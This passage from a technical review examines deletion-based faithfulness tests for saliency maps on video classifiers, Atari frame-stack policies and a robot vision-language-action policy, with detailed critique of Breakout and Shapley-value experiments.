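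Other methods search for a mask instead of scoring fixed patches. Li and colleagues extended a method called Extremal Perturbation, which looks for the small region of a photograph that best preserves the classifier's answer. Their version for video spreads one budget over all frames:

$$M_v=\operatorname*{argmax}_{M:\ \sum_t\lVert m_t\rVert_1=vTHW}\ \Phi_c(M\otimes X)$$

Here $X$ is a clip of $T$ frames, each $H$ by $W$ pixels, $m_t$ is the mask for frame $t$, and $v$ is the fraction of all pixels to keep. The operation $\otimes$ keeps the marked pixels and blurs the rest, and $\Phi_c$ is the probability of class $c$. The search can choose all the kept pixels from one frame or divide them among several. For a frame stack with $v$ = 1%, it would keep 282 pixel values.

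An unconstrained search for a mask tends to find scattered pixels that exploit the network, so Li and colleagues' method, STEP, adds a penalty that gathers the mask into blobs connected in space and time. They argue that penalising changes between neighbouring frames would work less well, because it pushes every frame towards the same mask. This matters for a stack, where the ball's mask has to move from frame to frame. However, their blobs span seven frames and would need to be much smaller to suit a stack of four.

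Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train a second network to produce a comparable mask for policies, covering all four frames. Training rewards masks that hide as much as possible while keeping the agent's actions and state values on the masked stacks close to the originals over episodes of 64 steps. In the maps for a driving game, cars stand out most in the last two frames and fade in the older ones. Shi and colleagues warn that these brightness levels are relative and depend on how strongly training favours hiding more of the input. A dim old frame may therefore still matter, and a per-frame deletion test that removes it late would not reveal this.

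### Scoring appearance and motion separately

Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Disentangling Where and When*, replace the single score with two. For each clip of eight frames, they search for an appearance mask, which marks pixels in every frame, and a motion mask, which gives each frame one number. Then they run separate deletion tests:

- For appearance, they blur pixels in the order of the appearance mask, while frames that the motion mask has rejected stay frozen.
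- For motion, they replace frames in the order of the motion mask, and each replaced frame becomes a copy of the nearest frame still in use.

They prefer blur to black because blur leaves the coarse content in place and keeps the clip closer to the training data. For motion, they argue that shuffling frames creates false trajectories and that blending neighbouring frames leaves ghost images.

EPIC-Kitchens-55 contains kitchen videos filmed from the cook's point of view, with each clip labeled with a verb and a noun. The networks that Vasu and colleagues tested on it predict the verb and noun separately, so the appearance test tracks the noun ("plate") and the motion test tracks the verb ("put down"). Something-Something V2 has 174 classes, such as "pushing something from left to right", that do not split into a noun and a verb, so both tests track the same class.

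The table gives the deletion scores for 9,385 clips from EPIC-Kitchens-55 and 200 from Something-Something V2 (lower is better). The number before each slash is for TSM, a convolutional network, and the number after it is for TimeSformer, a transformer. "Frame mask" means that Vasu and colleagues added a ranking of frames to a method that lacked one.

| Map | EPIC, appearance | EPIC, motion | Something-Something, appearance | Something-Something, motion |
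|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.18 / 0.14 | – | 0.14 / 0.18 | – |
| Extremal Perturbation with frame mask | 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.50 / 0.37 | **0.08** / 0.13 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
| STEP | 0.23 / 0.17 | – | 0.17 / 0.24 | – |
| STEP with frame mask | 0.20 / 0.18 | 0.62 / 0.54 | 0.15 / 0.22 | 0.44 / 0.56 |
| One combined mask | 0.22 / 0.16 | – | 0.18 / 0.29 | – |
| Separate appearance and motion masks | **0.10** / **0.08** | **0.21** / **0.25** | 0.11 / **0.10** | **0.11** / **0.32** |

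The separate masks do best in every comparison except appearance for TSM on Something-Something V2. In that case, Extremal Perturbation with a frame mask scores 0.08 on appearance, better than their 0.11, but 0.39 on motion, worse than their 0.11. Measuring only appearance here would have picked the wrong overall winner, and measuring only motion would have hidden the exception, which is good evidence for reporting both.

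The result is weaker evidence that the separate masks are more faithful, because Vasu and colleagues searched for them with the same blur and frame copying that the tests use, and chose the search settings on held-out clips to get low deletion and high insertion scores. The comparison with the combined mask is fairer because the same pipeline produced that mask with the same blur. The combined mask's appearance score on EPIC-Kitchens-55 was 0.22 for TSM, about twice that of the separate masks.

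A low motion score also does not mean that the marked frames are enough for the network to give its answer. On Something-Something V2, TSM's answers depended on the frames that the motion mask marked, which were on average 22% of the eight input frames. With those frames alone, the network gave its original answer for only 13% of the clips.

Frame copying can create false motion. Vasu and colleagues argue that it reduces motion to exactly zero, because the copies form blocks of identical frames, but this is true only if one frame survives. If the oldest and newest frames both survive, the nearest-frame rule changes the ball's positions from 30, 33, 36, 39 to 30, 30, 39, 39. The ball stands still, jumps nine pixels and stands still again. In a stack of four frames, a false jump like this occurs whenever the test keeps two frames that are not adjacent in the stack.

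A policy outputs probabilities or values for actions, with no obvious counterpart to the verb and the noun. It therefore resembles the networks for Something-Something V2, which have a single set of classes. For these networks, Vasu and colleagues guided the motion mask towards frames with a lot of movement, as measured by optical flow. On 50 clips, this guidance raised the motion insertion score from 0.186 to 0.334 but worsened the motion deletion score from 0.096 to 0.152. The marked frames became more sufficient and the mask less selective. Using two masks also does not guarantee that the network handles appearance and motion separately. Vasu and colleagues found that the unintended influences, of the noun output on the motion mask and of the verb output on the appearance mask, were about as large as the intended ones.

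One use of the separate scores would also work for policies. On a third collection of kitchen videos, the networks recognised "wash" with about 90% confidence while the motion mask kept an average of only 0.8 of the eight frames. Vasu and colleagues suspect that the networks recognise the sink and running water instead of the movement, and suggest checking this by freezing the clip on one frame. They had only five such clips, so they present this as a hypothesis. For the Breakout policy, the equivalent is a stack that repeats frame 39 four times. If the policy's output hardly changes on that stack, its choice at that moment probably doesn't depend on the ball's direction.

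### Hiding, repeating and shuffling frames

Tests that damage whole frames need no saliency map and can show which frames a network uses at all. *Temporal Preservation over Processing* (Tomotaki-Dawoud, Hilsmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of these tests on video detectors, which draw boxes around objects or mark body points. One network takes the frames as channels of a single image, as a DQN does, and the other uses filters that also slide through time. Both made predictions about the last frame of a clip lasting about two seconds, which was either 12 frames from an operating room or 20 frames of dairy cows walking.

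Each hidden frame was replaced with a uniform image in the dataset's average colour. The table shows detection accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Operating room, stacked frames | Operating room, filters through time | Cows, stacked frames | Cows, filters through time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.852 | 0.868 | 0.953 | 0.960 |
| Hide the last frame | 0.088 | 0.344 | 0.246 | 0.880 |
| Keep only the last frame | 0.743 | 0.767 | 0.000 | 0.390 |
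| Shuffle all frames | 0.781 | 0.813 | 0.483 | 0.560 |
| Shuffle all but the last | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.809 | 0.669 |
| Repeat frames (every third one) | 0.831 | 0.841 | 0.954 | 0.950 |

Hiding the last frame nearly destroyed the accuracy of the network with stacked frames on both tasks. The network with filters through time recovered most of the cows' poses from the earlier frames. A network that takes stacked frames as channels evidently doesn't learn to fill in a missing newest frame, even if the older ones contain enough information. Atari policies with stacked input might behave the same way, and blanking the ball in the newest frame would then hurt them far more than it would hurt the ideal extrapolating policy. But the detectors learned from labelled frames rather than rewards, so this needs testing on policies.

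Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues conclude that the stacked network relies on the last frame and does little real reasoning over time. The operating-room results fit that description, but the cow results fit it poorly, because the network scored 0.000 when it had only the last frame, and shuffling the earlier frames lowered its score by 0.144. Either the network used the earlier frames in some way, or nineteen frames of uniform colour were so unlike its training clips that its output became meaningless. The test cannot distinguish these explanations. Filling every position with a copy of the last frame would have been a better control for the second.

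The order of frames needs its own control because a full shuffle usually moves the last frame too, which mixes the effects of scrambling the order and losing the newest view. Only six of the 24 possible orders of a four-frame stack leave the newest frame in place, and one of those is the original order. Shuffling only the earlier frames isolates the effect of their order. This made almost no difference in the operating room but lowered both networks' accuracy for the cows.

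Repeating frames made little difference anywhere, at most 0.027. The clips contain many near-identical frames, so replacing some of them with neighbours removes little information. A four-frame stack has much less redundancy. In the ball example, copying one frame over the next changes the ball's newest position, its speed or both. Evidence that video networks tolerate repeated frames therefore only weakly supports treating a repeated frame as a harmless fill in a policy's stack.

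### How much policies use the older frames

These choices matter less if a policy hardly uses its older frames. The evidence on how much policies use them comes from several years and quite different methods.

*An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) collected networks trained by seven learning algorithms on 55 Atari games. For a sample of games, with three networks per game, it measured the average size of the weights on each frame in the first layer, where the frames are still separate, relative to the newest frame. In networks trained by four gradient-based algorithms (DQN, Rainbow, Ape-X and A2C), the weights on past frames were smaller than those on the present one. They were not smaller in networks trained by evolutionary algorithms, which vary the weights at random and build on the variants that score well. One of those evolutionary algorithms also penalises large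 weights, so the penalty alone does not explain the smaller weights on past frames.

The size of a frame's weights is a crude measure of how much the network uses that frame. Later layers can amplify a small signal, and a unit that detects change needs large weights on an old frame and a new one even when their contributions nearly cancel. Such and colleagues therefore compared their measure, the average weight on the three past frames divided by the weight on the present frame, with a 2016 study by Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin. That study used information theory to estimate how far a DQN's actions depend on memory, and identified eight games out of 49 where they do. Three of the top four games by Such and colleagues' measure were among the eight, as were six of the top twelve. About two of the top twelve would match if the measures were unrelated. The agreement suggests that old frames matter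 much more in some games than in others, so a test that treats them alike in every game will probably be wrong for some games.

The use of older frames can also vary within one game. Chen and Yi (2017), in *The Game Imitation*, trained a network to imitate a human player of the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Its input was four frames a sixth of a second apart, and it processed each frame in a separate branch before merging them, so each frame has its own gradient map. The maps were strongest on the older frames when the character was flying away, which is sensible because a trajectory takes several frames to see, and on the newest frames when danger was near. However, Chen and Yi show maps only for selected moments and do not check them independently. The network predicted the player's buttons only about one percentage point more accurately than a network that saw a single frame, though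 they report that it played noticeably better in live matches.

Shi and colleagues came closer to a deletion test on a policy. They took trained agents that see four frames, hid the relevant content in chosen frames while the agents played, and recorded the average return. With the frames numbered from oldest to newest:

- Hiding content in frame 1, 2 or 3 alone did not noticeably lower the return.
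- Hiding it in frame 4 lowered the return more than hiding it in any single older frame.
- Hiding it in frames 3 and 4 lowered the return further, and hiding it in 2, 3 and 4 or in all four brought the agent close to collapse.
- Hiding it in frames 1, 2 and 3 lowered the return without a collapse.

The ball example would predict this for a policy with redundant frames, where any single old frame is expendable but the old frames together are not. Per-frame occlusion would give each old frame a score near zero. The results do not cleanly measure each frame's importance, partly because the agent kept playing, and a screen hidden as the newest frame came back uncovered one step later. The agents also had a recurrent layer that could carry information from earlier stacks.

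Shi and colleagues then trained a new mask network for each way of hiding frames. When they hid the newest frame's content, the new masks marked more of the older frames, which the researchers take as a sign that the agent had shifted its attention there. But the agent's weights had not changed, and a mask network cannot preserve the agent's behaviour by marking hidden content, so part of the shift follows from how they trained the masks.

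In their last experiment, Shi and colleagues trained agents with different numbers of frames. Agents with a recurrent layer that received only the current frame did badly, and the return, averaged over five runs for each length, rose as the stack grew from one frame to four. An agent without a recurrent layer did about as well as its recurrent counterpart. They conclude that a recurrent layer does not replace a frame stack. Like other tests that retrain, the experiment shows what a learner gains from older frames, but an agent trained with four frames may still ignore some of them in a given situation. Castro's finding that DQN's scores depend on the length of the stack has the same limitation.

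A tester can more directly measure how much a particular trained policy uses older frames by running it on every combination of kept and blanked frames, which takes only sixteen runs for each recorded four-frame stack. These runs would show whether any single frame is sufficient, whether any single frame is necessary, and which pairs of frames can substitute for each other. Repeating the runs with the newest frame copied over the older ones, instead of blanking them, would show how much of any drop came from losing motion and how much from the blanks themselves.

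## Deleting pixels while the agent plays

Running a policy on recorded stacks shows which action it would choose next. A tester can find out whether a different choice would lower the score only by letting the agent play on, because the effect depends on what happens afterwards.

In a closed-loop pixel test, the tester repeats these steps until the episode ends:

1. Compute a saliency map on the true frame stack, for the action that the policy prefers there.
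2. Overwrite the highest-scored pixels, say the top 1%, with the fill value.
3. Run the policy on the damaged stack and carry out the action that it prefers now.
4. Let the game draw its next screen and add that screen, undamaged, to the true stack.

The tester records the episode's score and then plays further episodes with larger fractions deleted. If the map ranks the right pixels highest, the score should drop after a small deletion. The curve of score against fraction deleted does not track any particular action. The map explains the action the policy prefers on the true stack, but the agent takes the action it prefers on the damaged one.

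A test can also keep the marked pixels and hide the rest. *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained policies on only the pixels that each saliency method's mask kept, then compared the methods by the policies' average return. Policies trained with the paper's own masks still played well. Because the policies saw only masked frames throughout training, the comparison has the same weakness as ROAR.

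### What changes when the agent plays on

Errors compound when pixels are deleted throughout an episode. A Breakout agent with five lives that misses 5% of balls returns 19 balls per life on average, or 95 in an episode. If deleting some pixels raises the miss rate to 20%, it returns 4 balls per life, or 20 in an episode. The deletion changes the outcome for 15 balls in 100, but the score falls by 79%, assuming that every returned ball earns the same number of points. A one-step test of the same deletion could find almost no change on most screens.

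Other changed actions are harmless, such as a wrong move while the ball is still travelling up the screen. Unlike a closed-loop test, a one-step test counts these changes.

Deleting pixels during play also leads the agent to screens that it would not otherwise reach. When Huber and colleagues compared saliency methods, they tested every method on the same 1,000 recorded states. During play, each method and each deletion level produces its own episode. An agent that loses its lives early mostly sees full walls and new serves, while an agent that plays well sees broken walls and tunnels. Two maps can therefore get different scores partly because they were tested on different screens.

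The frame stack also complicates the test because each frame enters the network four times, once as the newest frame and then as an older one at each of the next three steps. Since the test draws a new map at every step, it may mask the ball in a frame when that frame is newest but leave it visible in the same frame one step later. A policy that extrapolates the ball's path then gets the ball's position a fifteenth of a second late. The tester could instead damage each frame once, when it arrives, and keep the damaged copy in the stack, which would resemble playing with a faulty camera. This needs a map of the newest frame alone, and it could give the same saliency method a quite different score.

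### Eight methods on two Breakout agents

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at Hamburg University of Applied Sciences, Helmboldt (2022) ran the closed-loop test on Breakout with two double DQN agents. Double DQN reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate Q-values by using one network to pick the best next action and another to estimate its value. The two agents had the same architecture and training settings, except that one received a signal whenever it lost a life and the other only at the end of the game. The first reached an average score of 380 and the second reached 38.

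The test covered eight methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, guided Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM's coarse map multiplied by the plain-gradient map), layer-wise relevance propagation, RISE, and LIME with two algorithms for cutting the screen into regions, Quickshift and Felzenszwalb. Each method gave one score per screen position. Helmboldt summed the absolute plain gradients over the four frames. LIME used the same regions for every frame, and RISE used the same random masks. The deletions were therefore joint masks, which used black fill and covered from 0 to 10% of the 7,056 positions.

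Helmboldt measured how much deletion it took to push the score below 5% of the agent's normal performance. With every brick counted as one point, the stronger agent normally scores 100, so its threshold is 5. A random agent scored 5 or less in 99% of 1,000 episodes.

| Method | Weaker agent | Stronger agent | Positions, stronger agent | Main deletions, stronger agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | **0.3%** | **0.5%** | 35 | the ball and part of the paddle |
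| RISE | 1.2% | 1.4% | 99 | a patch of bricks on the right |
| LIME (Quickshift) | never | 1.4% | 99 | a stripe of middle bricks |
| Plain gradients | 1.4% | 1.5% | 106 | the ball on some screens, bits of the lower bricks |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1.6% | 2.4% | 169 | connected areas, sometimes with the ball or paddle |
| Grad-CAM | never | 2.7% | 191 | large patches, sometimes with the ball or paddle |
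| LIME (Felzenszwalb) | 2.0% | 4.6% | 325 | stripes of middle and upper bricks |
| SmoothGrad | never | never | – | mostly empty background |

Deleting only the 35 positions that relevance propagation ranked highest ruined the stronger agent's game. A joint mask needs 16 positions to remove a moving four-pixel ball from all four frames, so a budget of 35 covers the ball and leaves little for anything else. With these maps, the ball disappeared from every screen, which makes Breakout unplayable, and a mask drawn by hand over the ball would probably have worked just as well. The result is good evidence that relevance propagation finds the ball, but it hardly tests how the method ranks less obvious features.

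Helmboldt suggests that SmoothGrad fails in Breakout because its random noise fills the empty area below the bricks with specks, which then get large gradients. This may be right, but with black fill the test could not have detected a good SmoothGrad map of that area. The "never" result may therefore be due to the fill as much as the map, as Picard and colleagues' proof for linear models would suggest.

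### How much a single episode can show

Helmboldt played one episode for each method at each deletion level, which saved a great deal of computing time. RISE ran the network 8,000 times per map, so an episode of 1,000 decisions would need 8 million runs for one point on the curve. The gradient-based maps were about thirty times as fast to compute as the LIME and RISE maps, so repeating episodes for the gradient-based methods would have taken much less time.

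Breakout scores vary a lot from one episode to the next. In the simple model of an agent that misses 5% of balls, the number of returned balls has a mean of 95 and a standard deviation of 44, so two episodes under identical conditions can differ by a factor of two. Averaging 20 episodes would reduce the standard deviation to about 10% of the mean.

For the weaker agent, Grad-CAM always deleted the same few rows at the top of the screen, which Helmboldt considers irrelevant to the game, yet the score jumped between 32% and 200% of normal as the deletion level changed. If those rows are irrelevant, all of that variation is noise. SmoothGrad's curve for this agent also peaked at twice the normal score. Helmboldt's explanation is that small changes can make a badly trained agent play better by accident.

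Noise matters more with a pass mark because the test uses the first dip below 5%. Suppose a damaged agent's true average is 10 bricks, twice the stronger agent's pass mark. In the simple model, it scores below 5 in about 14% of episodes. If its average stays at 10 over ten successive deletion levels, with one episode each, the chance of at least one dip is about 79%. A method with an erratic curve can therefore look better than one whose curve declines steadily.

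This probably affected the ranking. RISE crossed the stronger agent's mark at 1.4%, but its curve then hovered slightly above the mark and settled below it only at 4.6%. Plain gradients and LIME with Quickshift settled at about 4%, and LIME with Felzenszwalb at about 8%. Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM crossed later than RISE but stayed below the mark apart from small peaks, so both would rank ahead of RISE if methods were judged by where their curves settled. For the weaker agent, relevance propagation's 0.3% came from a downward spike in a curve that kept swinging between 0 and 35% of normal. That agent's mark is also very low, at 5% of a score of 38, or under 2 points, so the agent can break only one brick in an entire game and stay below it.

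With relevance propagation, the stronger agent's score fell below 5% when 0.5% of pixels were deleted and stayed below 5% at every higher level, so an unlucky episode cannot explain the collapse. The evidence for the order of the methods in the middle of the table is much weaker.

Helmboldt reports no random-order control. The comparison with random play shows what total failure looks like, but not how the agent plays after the test deletes 99 arbitrary positions. Random deletions would hit on average 0.2 of the 16 positions that hold the ball, and the rest would leave black specks in the bricks or change nothing. An agent might ignore the specks or play much worse because of them. RISE and LIME delete connected patches, so a fair control for them would be a patch of the same size and shape at a random place in the wall.

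### Bricks gone, ball in full view

The strangest result came from the LIME and RISE maps. The test blacked out part of the brick wall but left the ball and paddle visible, which would hardly bother a human player, yet the stronger agent lost over 95% of its score. Helmboldt concludes that the agents use the bricks as reference points and that the gradient-based and perturbation-based maps are both correct, and recommends using relevance propagation and RISE together.

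The performance of Beylier and colleagues' DQNs collapsed on recoloured bricks, which suggests that the agents may well rely on the bricks. But recoloured bricks are as unfamiliar as missing ones, so neither experiment shows whether a DQN uses the wall to choose its moves or plays badly whenever the wall looks odd.

The walls in Helmboldt's test did look odd. In normal play the ball mostly wears the wall down from below, so a gap in the middle rows above intact lower bricks is rare. A DQN's top two actions often have close Q-values, so a modest disturbance could change which one it picks. Blacking out bricks probably shifts all the Q-values a lot, and if the shift differs slightly between actions, the agent's choice changes on many screens. LIME and RISE would also mark the bricks in this case, because both track the chosen action's Q-value.

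To decide between the explanations, a tester could replace the wall in the policy's input instead of cutting holes in the wall. The game itself would keep its real wall.

| What the policy sees | Score if it relies on the marked bricks | Score if odd walls confuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked bricks blacked out | low | low |
| An equally large patch blacked out elsewhere in the wall | clearly higher | about as low |
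| An intact-looking wall from another moment of normal play | low | near normal |

The wall in the last row looks like walls the policy has seen before but does not match the real one. If the agent still plays normally, the actual state of the wall cannot matter much to its moves. If the score is low in all three rows, the agent probably relies on the wall as a whole, and the low scores are not evidence that the map picked out the right bricks. Each row would need about 20 episodes, and the borrowed walls should come from screens with the ball in a similar place, so that the ball does not appear inside a brick.

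If the game's internals can be edited, the mirrored screens made by Atrey and colleagues offer another check. Besides the mirrored wall, they made a version with the bricks, ball and paddle all mirrored. They used these screens to study saliency, but the agent's score on them would be just as informative. A fully mirrored game is as easy to play as the original, so an agent that fails at it has trouble with unfamiliar layouts in general.

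### What drives an action and what the agent needs to score

If the swapped walls show that the agent uses the bricks, the bricks could still matter in different ways. They could determine many of its moves without affecting its score, if the alternative moves were just as good. Or they could matter on only a few screens where a wrong move loses a life.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* illustrates the difference with an agent crossing a city. At a junction, the agent turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise, and both routes are equally short. The sign determines which way the agent turns but contributes nothing to its performance.

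*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives a numerical example. A car follows signs that show a direction and a distance. Each move costs 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 10. At the first junction, both turns lead to the goal, with a return of 8. At the second, the correct turn returns 9, and the wrong one takes the car off the map and returns −1. One version of the car reads only the direction and guesses if it cannot see it. Seeing the direction raises the probability of the correct turn from 0.5 to 1 at both junctions, so the direction contributes 0.5 to the action each time. It contributes 0 to the return at the first junction and 5 at the second, where guessing returns 4 on average instead of 9.

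A curve of action probabilities would treat the two junctions alike, whereas the return separates them. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is a general way to calculate such contributions:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, and $v(C)$ is the quantity to explain when the agent observes only the features in $C$. The formula averages how much feature $i$ adds to $v$ over every order in which the features could be revealed. A deletion test uses only the order given by the map.

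For explaining an action, $v(C)$ is the probability of that action. For explaining performance, it is the expected return, which the 2023 paper defines in two ways. The local version hides features from the agent only in the state being explained, while the global version hides them in every state. Helmboldt's test resembles the global version because it damages the input at every step.

A pixel test could also copy the local version. The tester would damage one stack, carry out the action the agent chose, and let the agent finish the episode on intact screens. Comparing the final score with that of an undamaged run from the same saved game would show how much damaging that one stack lowered the score. No later damage would add to the loss, and every saliency method could start from the same saved games.

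#### When more information hurts

The performance version can produce different results even on a screen where the action matters. In one small grid world from the 2023 paper, the horizontal coordinate contributes more than the vertical one to the probability of the best move, but both contribute equally to the return because the horizontal coordinate also makes the worst move more likely. A deletion curve that tracks only the best action doesn't show which wrong action replaces it.

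Information can also hurt an agent's performance. In a game where a taxi has to fetch a passenger, knowing the destination lowers the expected return before the pickup, because an agent that can see the destination but not the passenger tends to drive to the destination too early. Deleting a pixel can therefore raise a score by removing information that misleads the agent. The weaker Breakout agent's doubled scores may not all be due to chance, but checking this would require repeated episodes.

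The inputs that contribute to a value estimate can also differ from those that contribute to performance. In tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays perfectly always draws, so its estimated return is zero in every position. No square contributes to that estimate, so a deletion curve of the state value would be flat. Yet when the opponent threatens to complete a line, the opponent's two marks contribute the most to the agent's performance, because the agent might not block if it couldn't see them.

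Such explanations still need testing. The 2025 version reports that the 2023 paper swapped the contributions of the taxi's two coordinates, and the 2023 paper had given a plausible reason for the swapped numbers. An explanation of why an agent needs the upper right bricks could be wrong just as easily.

#### Hiding a feature without painting it over

To calculate $v(C)$, one has to decide how the agent acts when some features are missing. Beechey and colleagues reject placeholder values, and *ReShap* (2026) warns against simple masking, for much the same reasons that make black pixels a doubtful fill. Beechey and colleagues instead average the policy over the states that share the known features:

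$$v(C)=\sum_{s'}p^{\pi}(s'\mid s_C)\,\pi(a\mid s')$$

Here $s_C$ is the known features of the current state, and $p^{\pi}(s'\mid s_C)$ is how often the agent is in state $s'$ when it observes those features. For the brick puzzle, this means averaging over real screens with the same ball, paddle and remaining bricks. The borrowed walls approximate this average. The policy receives only states that occur in play, so an odd-looking input cannot cause the change.

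This solution can mislead anyone who wants to know what a network relies on. In the example with the two junctions, "right" always appears with 10 miles and "left" with 2 miles, so the average splits the credit equally between direction and distance, 0.25 each, even if the car's network ignores the distance. The same would happen in a frame stack, where the older frames largely determine where the ball is in the newest one. Frames that the network ignores would receive credit for information it takes from other frames.

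Filling in the hidden features independently of the known ones avoids this. It would give the direction 0.5 and the distance 0. But it creates impossible signs, such as "left, 10 miles", and a policy's behavior on those is hard to interpret. Beechey and colleagues prefer the first approach because networks tend to use every input to some degree. The choice seems less clear for a faithfulness test, which is supposed to catch maps that give credit to unused pixels.

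#### From sixteen squares to a screen

Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating every combination of features, and the number of combinations doubles with each added feature. The largest example that Beechey and colleagues solve this way is a Minesweeper board with 16 squares and about 175,000 states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* trains one network to estimate $v(C)$ and another to output the Shapley values directly. On a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, the error against exact values fell below 0.01. Training also converged on a version with 36 features, far fewer than the 28,224 numbers in an Atari stack, but there were no exact values to check the results against.

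The 2023 paper suggests grouping features for problems that involve vision. In Breakout, the ball, paddle, bricks and border would make four groups and sixteen combinations. At 20 episodes per combination, a tester would need 320 episodes to measure what each object contributes to the return. Measuring what each object contributes to the action probabilities would need only recorded screens. The tester could then add up a saliency map's scores within each object and compare the totals separately with the two sets of contributions. These comparisons would not show whether the map ranks the pixels within an object correctly.

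*BXRL* (2026) points out that even exact contributions to the return capture only how useful a feature's information is for making good decisions. In Breakout, every point comes from the bricks, but their contribution would be zero if an agent scored just as well without seeing them. The paper proposes replacing the return with a measure of whichever behaviour one wants to explain, such as how often the agent digs a tunnel.

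Hiding an object can also make the return less predictable without lowering its average. *EXPOSURE* (Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) calculates Shapley values for the variance of the return, which it splits into a part due to missing features and a part due to the game's own randomness. The agent uses the same network, which can handle masked inputs, to choose its actions and to explain them, so hidden features don't have to be filled in with values the network has never seen. The paper tests the method on tic-tac-toe and Minesweeper, where its results can be compared with exact values. The method does not carry over directly to an ordinary DQN, which has never learned to act with part of the screen missing.

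## Deleting stretches of an episode

The closed-loop pixel test on Breakout damages every screen, so its score does not show when the damage kept the agent from earning points. A saliency map of one decision cannot show this either, because it describes how much the decision depends on the pixels and does not measure the decision's effect on the game.

Suppose a deletion on a single screen $s$ changes the action probabilities from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, and the agent then plays on with intact input. The expected change in return is

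$$\Delta R=\sum_a\big[\pi'(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big]\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

A one-step deletion test on action probabilities measures only the part in square brackets. Suppose that on one Breakout screen, the ball is rising towards the bricks, and the deletion cuts the probability of "left" from 0.95 to 0.10. The paddle drifts the wrong way for a step or two but is back in place long before the ball comes down. All actions have nearly the same Q-value, so the change in return is close to zero. On a second screen, the ball is about to land and only "left" reaches it. The deletion lowers the probability of "left" from 0.95 to 0.85. For the agent that misses 5% of balls, catching this one leads to an average of 20 returned balls, including this one, so the deletion loses an average of 0.10 × 20 = 2 of them. A one-step test would score the harmless deletion more than eight times as high as the harmful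 one.

A network's own Q-values could supply the missing weights, but they are only estimates. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) used a standard importance measure, based on gaps between Q-values, to pick an agent's best run at Acrobot, a game about swinging up a jointed pendulum. Several runs that branched off from it were shorter, and therefore better. Rerunning the episode after the change avoids relying on such estimates.

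### One input, one phase, thirty robot tasks

Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, did this with a simulated robot arm. Their policy, OpenVLA-OFT, is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. It learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, so it has no Q-values, and the outcome is simply whether the robot completes its task. The policy has four types of input: a fixed camera, a camera on the wrist, eight numbers describing the arm's state, and the instruction. Kim and Park tested it on 30 tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, as follows:

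1. Run the policy with intact inputs until it completes the task once. This is the reference run.
2. Cut the reference run into phases at the points where the arm's movements change most. The policy plans eight actions at a time, so move each cut to the nearest multiple of eight steps. This gives three to six phases per task.
3. Treat each input type in each phase as one block. A task with five phases has 20 blocks.
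4. Restart from the same initial state, replace the inputs in the chosen blocks, and let the policy act until the episode ends.

The test replaces a deleted camera image with an average image for that group of tasks, a deleted arm state with an average state, and a deleted instruction with empty text. All other inputs come live from the simulator, so they show the effects of the robot's earlier actions.

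Each block's score is its Shapley value for the success rate. Twenty blocks have over a million combinations, so Kim and Park sampled 128 random orders of the blocks, which takes 2,688 runs for a five-phase task. They checked the sampling on artificial games small enough for exact calculation, where the average error was below 0.03 and the rank correlation with the exact values was above 0.89.

In 25 of the 30 tasks, the input type with the highest score changed at least once from one phase to the next. In the Goal group of tasks, for example, the instruction contributed a lot early on, and the wrist camera and arm state contributed more later. A map with one score per input type for the whole episode would not show these changes.

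In the deletion test, Kim and Park replaced the one to five highest-scored blocks and measured how far the success rate fell. The deletion score is the size of that drop, so a higher score is better here, as with AOPC. In the insertion test, they kept only the highest-scored blocks and measured how much success these restored.

| Ranking of the blocks | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values from closed-loop runs | **0.810** | **0.104** |
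| Shapley values within one phase at a time | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Loss of success from replacing one block alone | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

The ranking based on the immediate change in the action uses only one step, and it does worse than the closed-loop rankings. Part of the gap comes from the test's design. The Shapley ranking is computed from runs with the same fill, starting state and measure of success as the test, which gives it an advantage similar to that of occlusion maps in an ordinary deletion test. The one-step ranking lacks this advantage, but its score was still about three quarters of the way from the random ranking's to the best ranking's.

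One-step measurements can fail much more badly than that. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) describes a robot policy without arm-state input that followed recorded demonstrations as accurately as the full policy, with an error 0.93 to 1.03 times as large, but failed in closed loop. When the experimenters restarted its failed runs from just before the grasp or at the grasp, the full policy rescued 94.4% and 91.7% of them, respectively, while the policy without arm state rescued only 5.6%. The arm state mattered at a particular moment, which was not visible in the average error over recorded steps.

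Insertion scores are low for every ranking, mainly because the test restores only five blocks. In a five-phase task, that amounts to one input type per phase, which is rarely enough for the robot. Kim and Park therefore use the insertion scores only to compare rankings. The difference between the Shapley ranking and the one-block-at-a-time ranking is unclear on deletion but clear on insertion, which makes sense if some blocks can substitute for others and so score low when replaced alone.

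Kim and Park also tested whether dividing an episode into phases helps to find the most important input type. They replaced the top-scored type for the whole episode. Success fell by 0.948 when the scores came from phases cut at changes of movement, by 0.931 with equally long phases, and by 0.915 with no phases. The differences are consistent but small. Because the test replaces the input type throughout the episode, it doesn't show whether the scores identify the right phase.

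#### Agreement across fills

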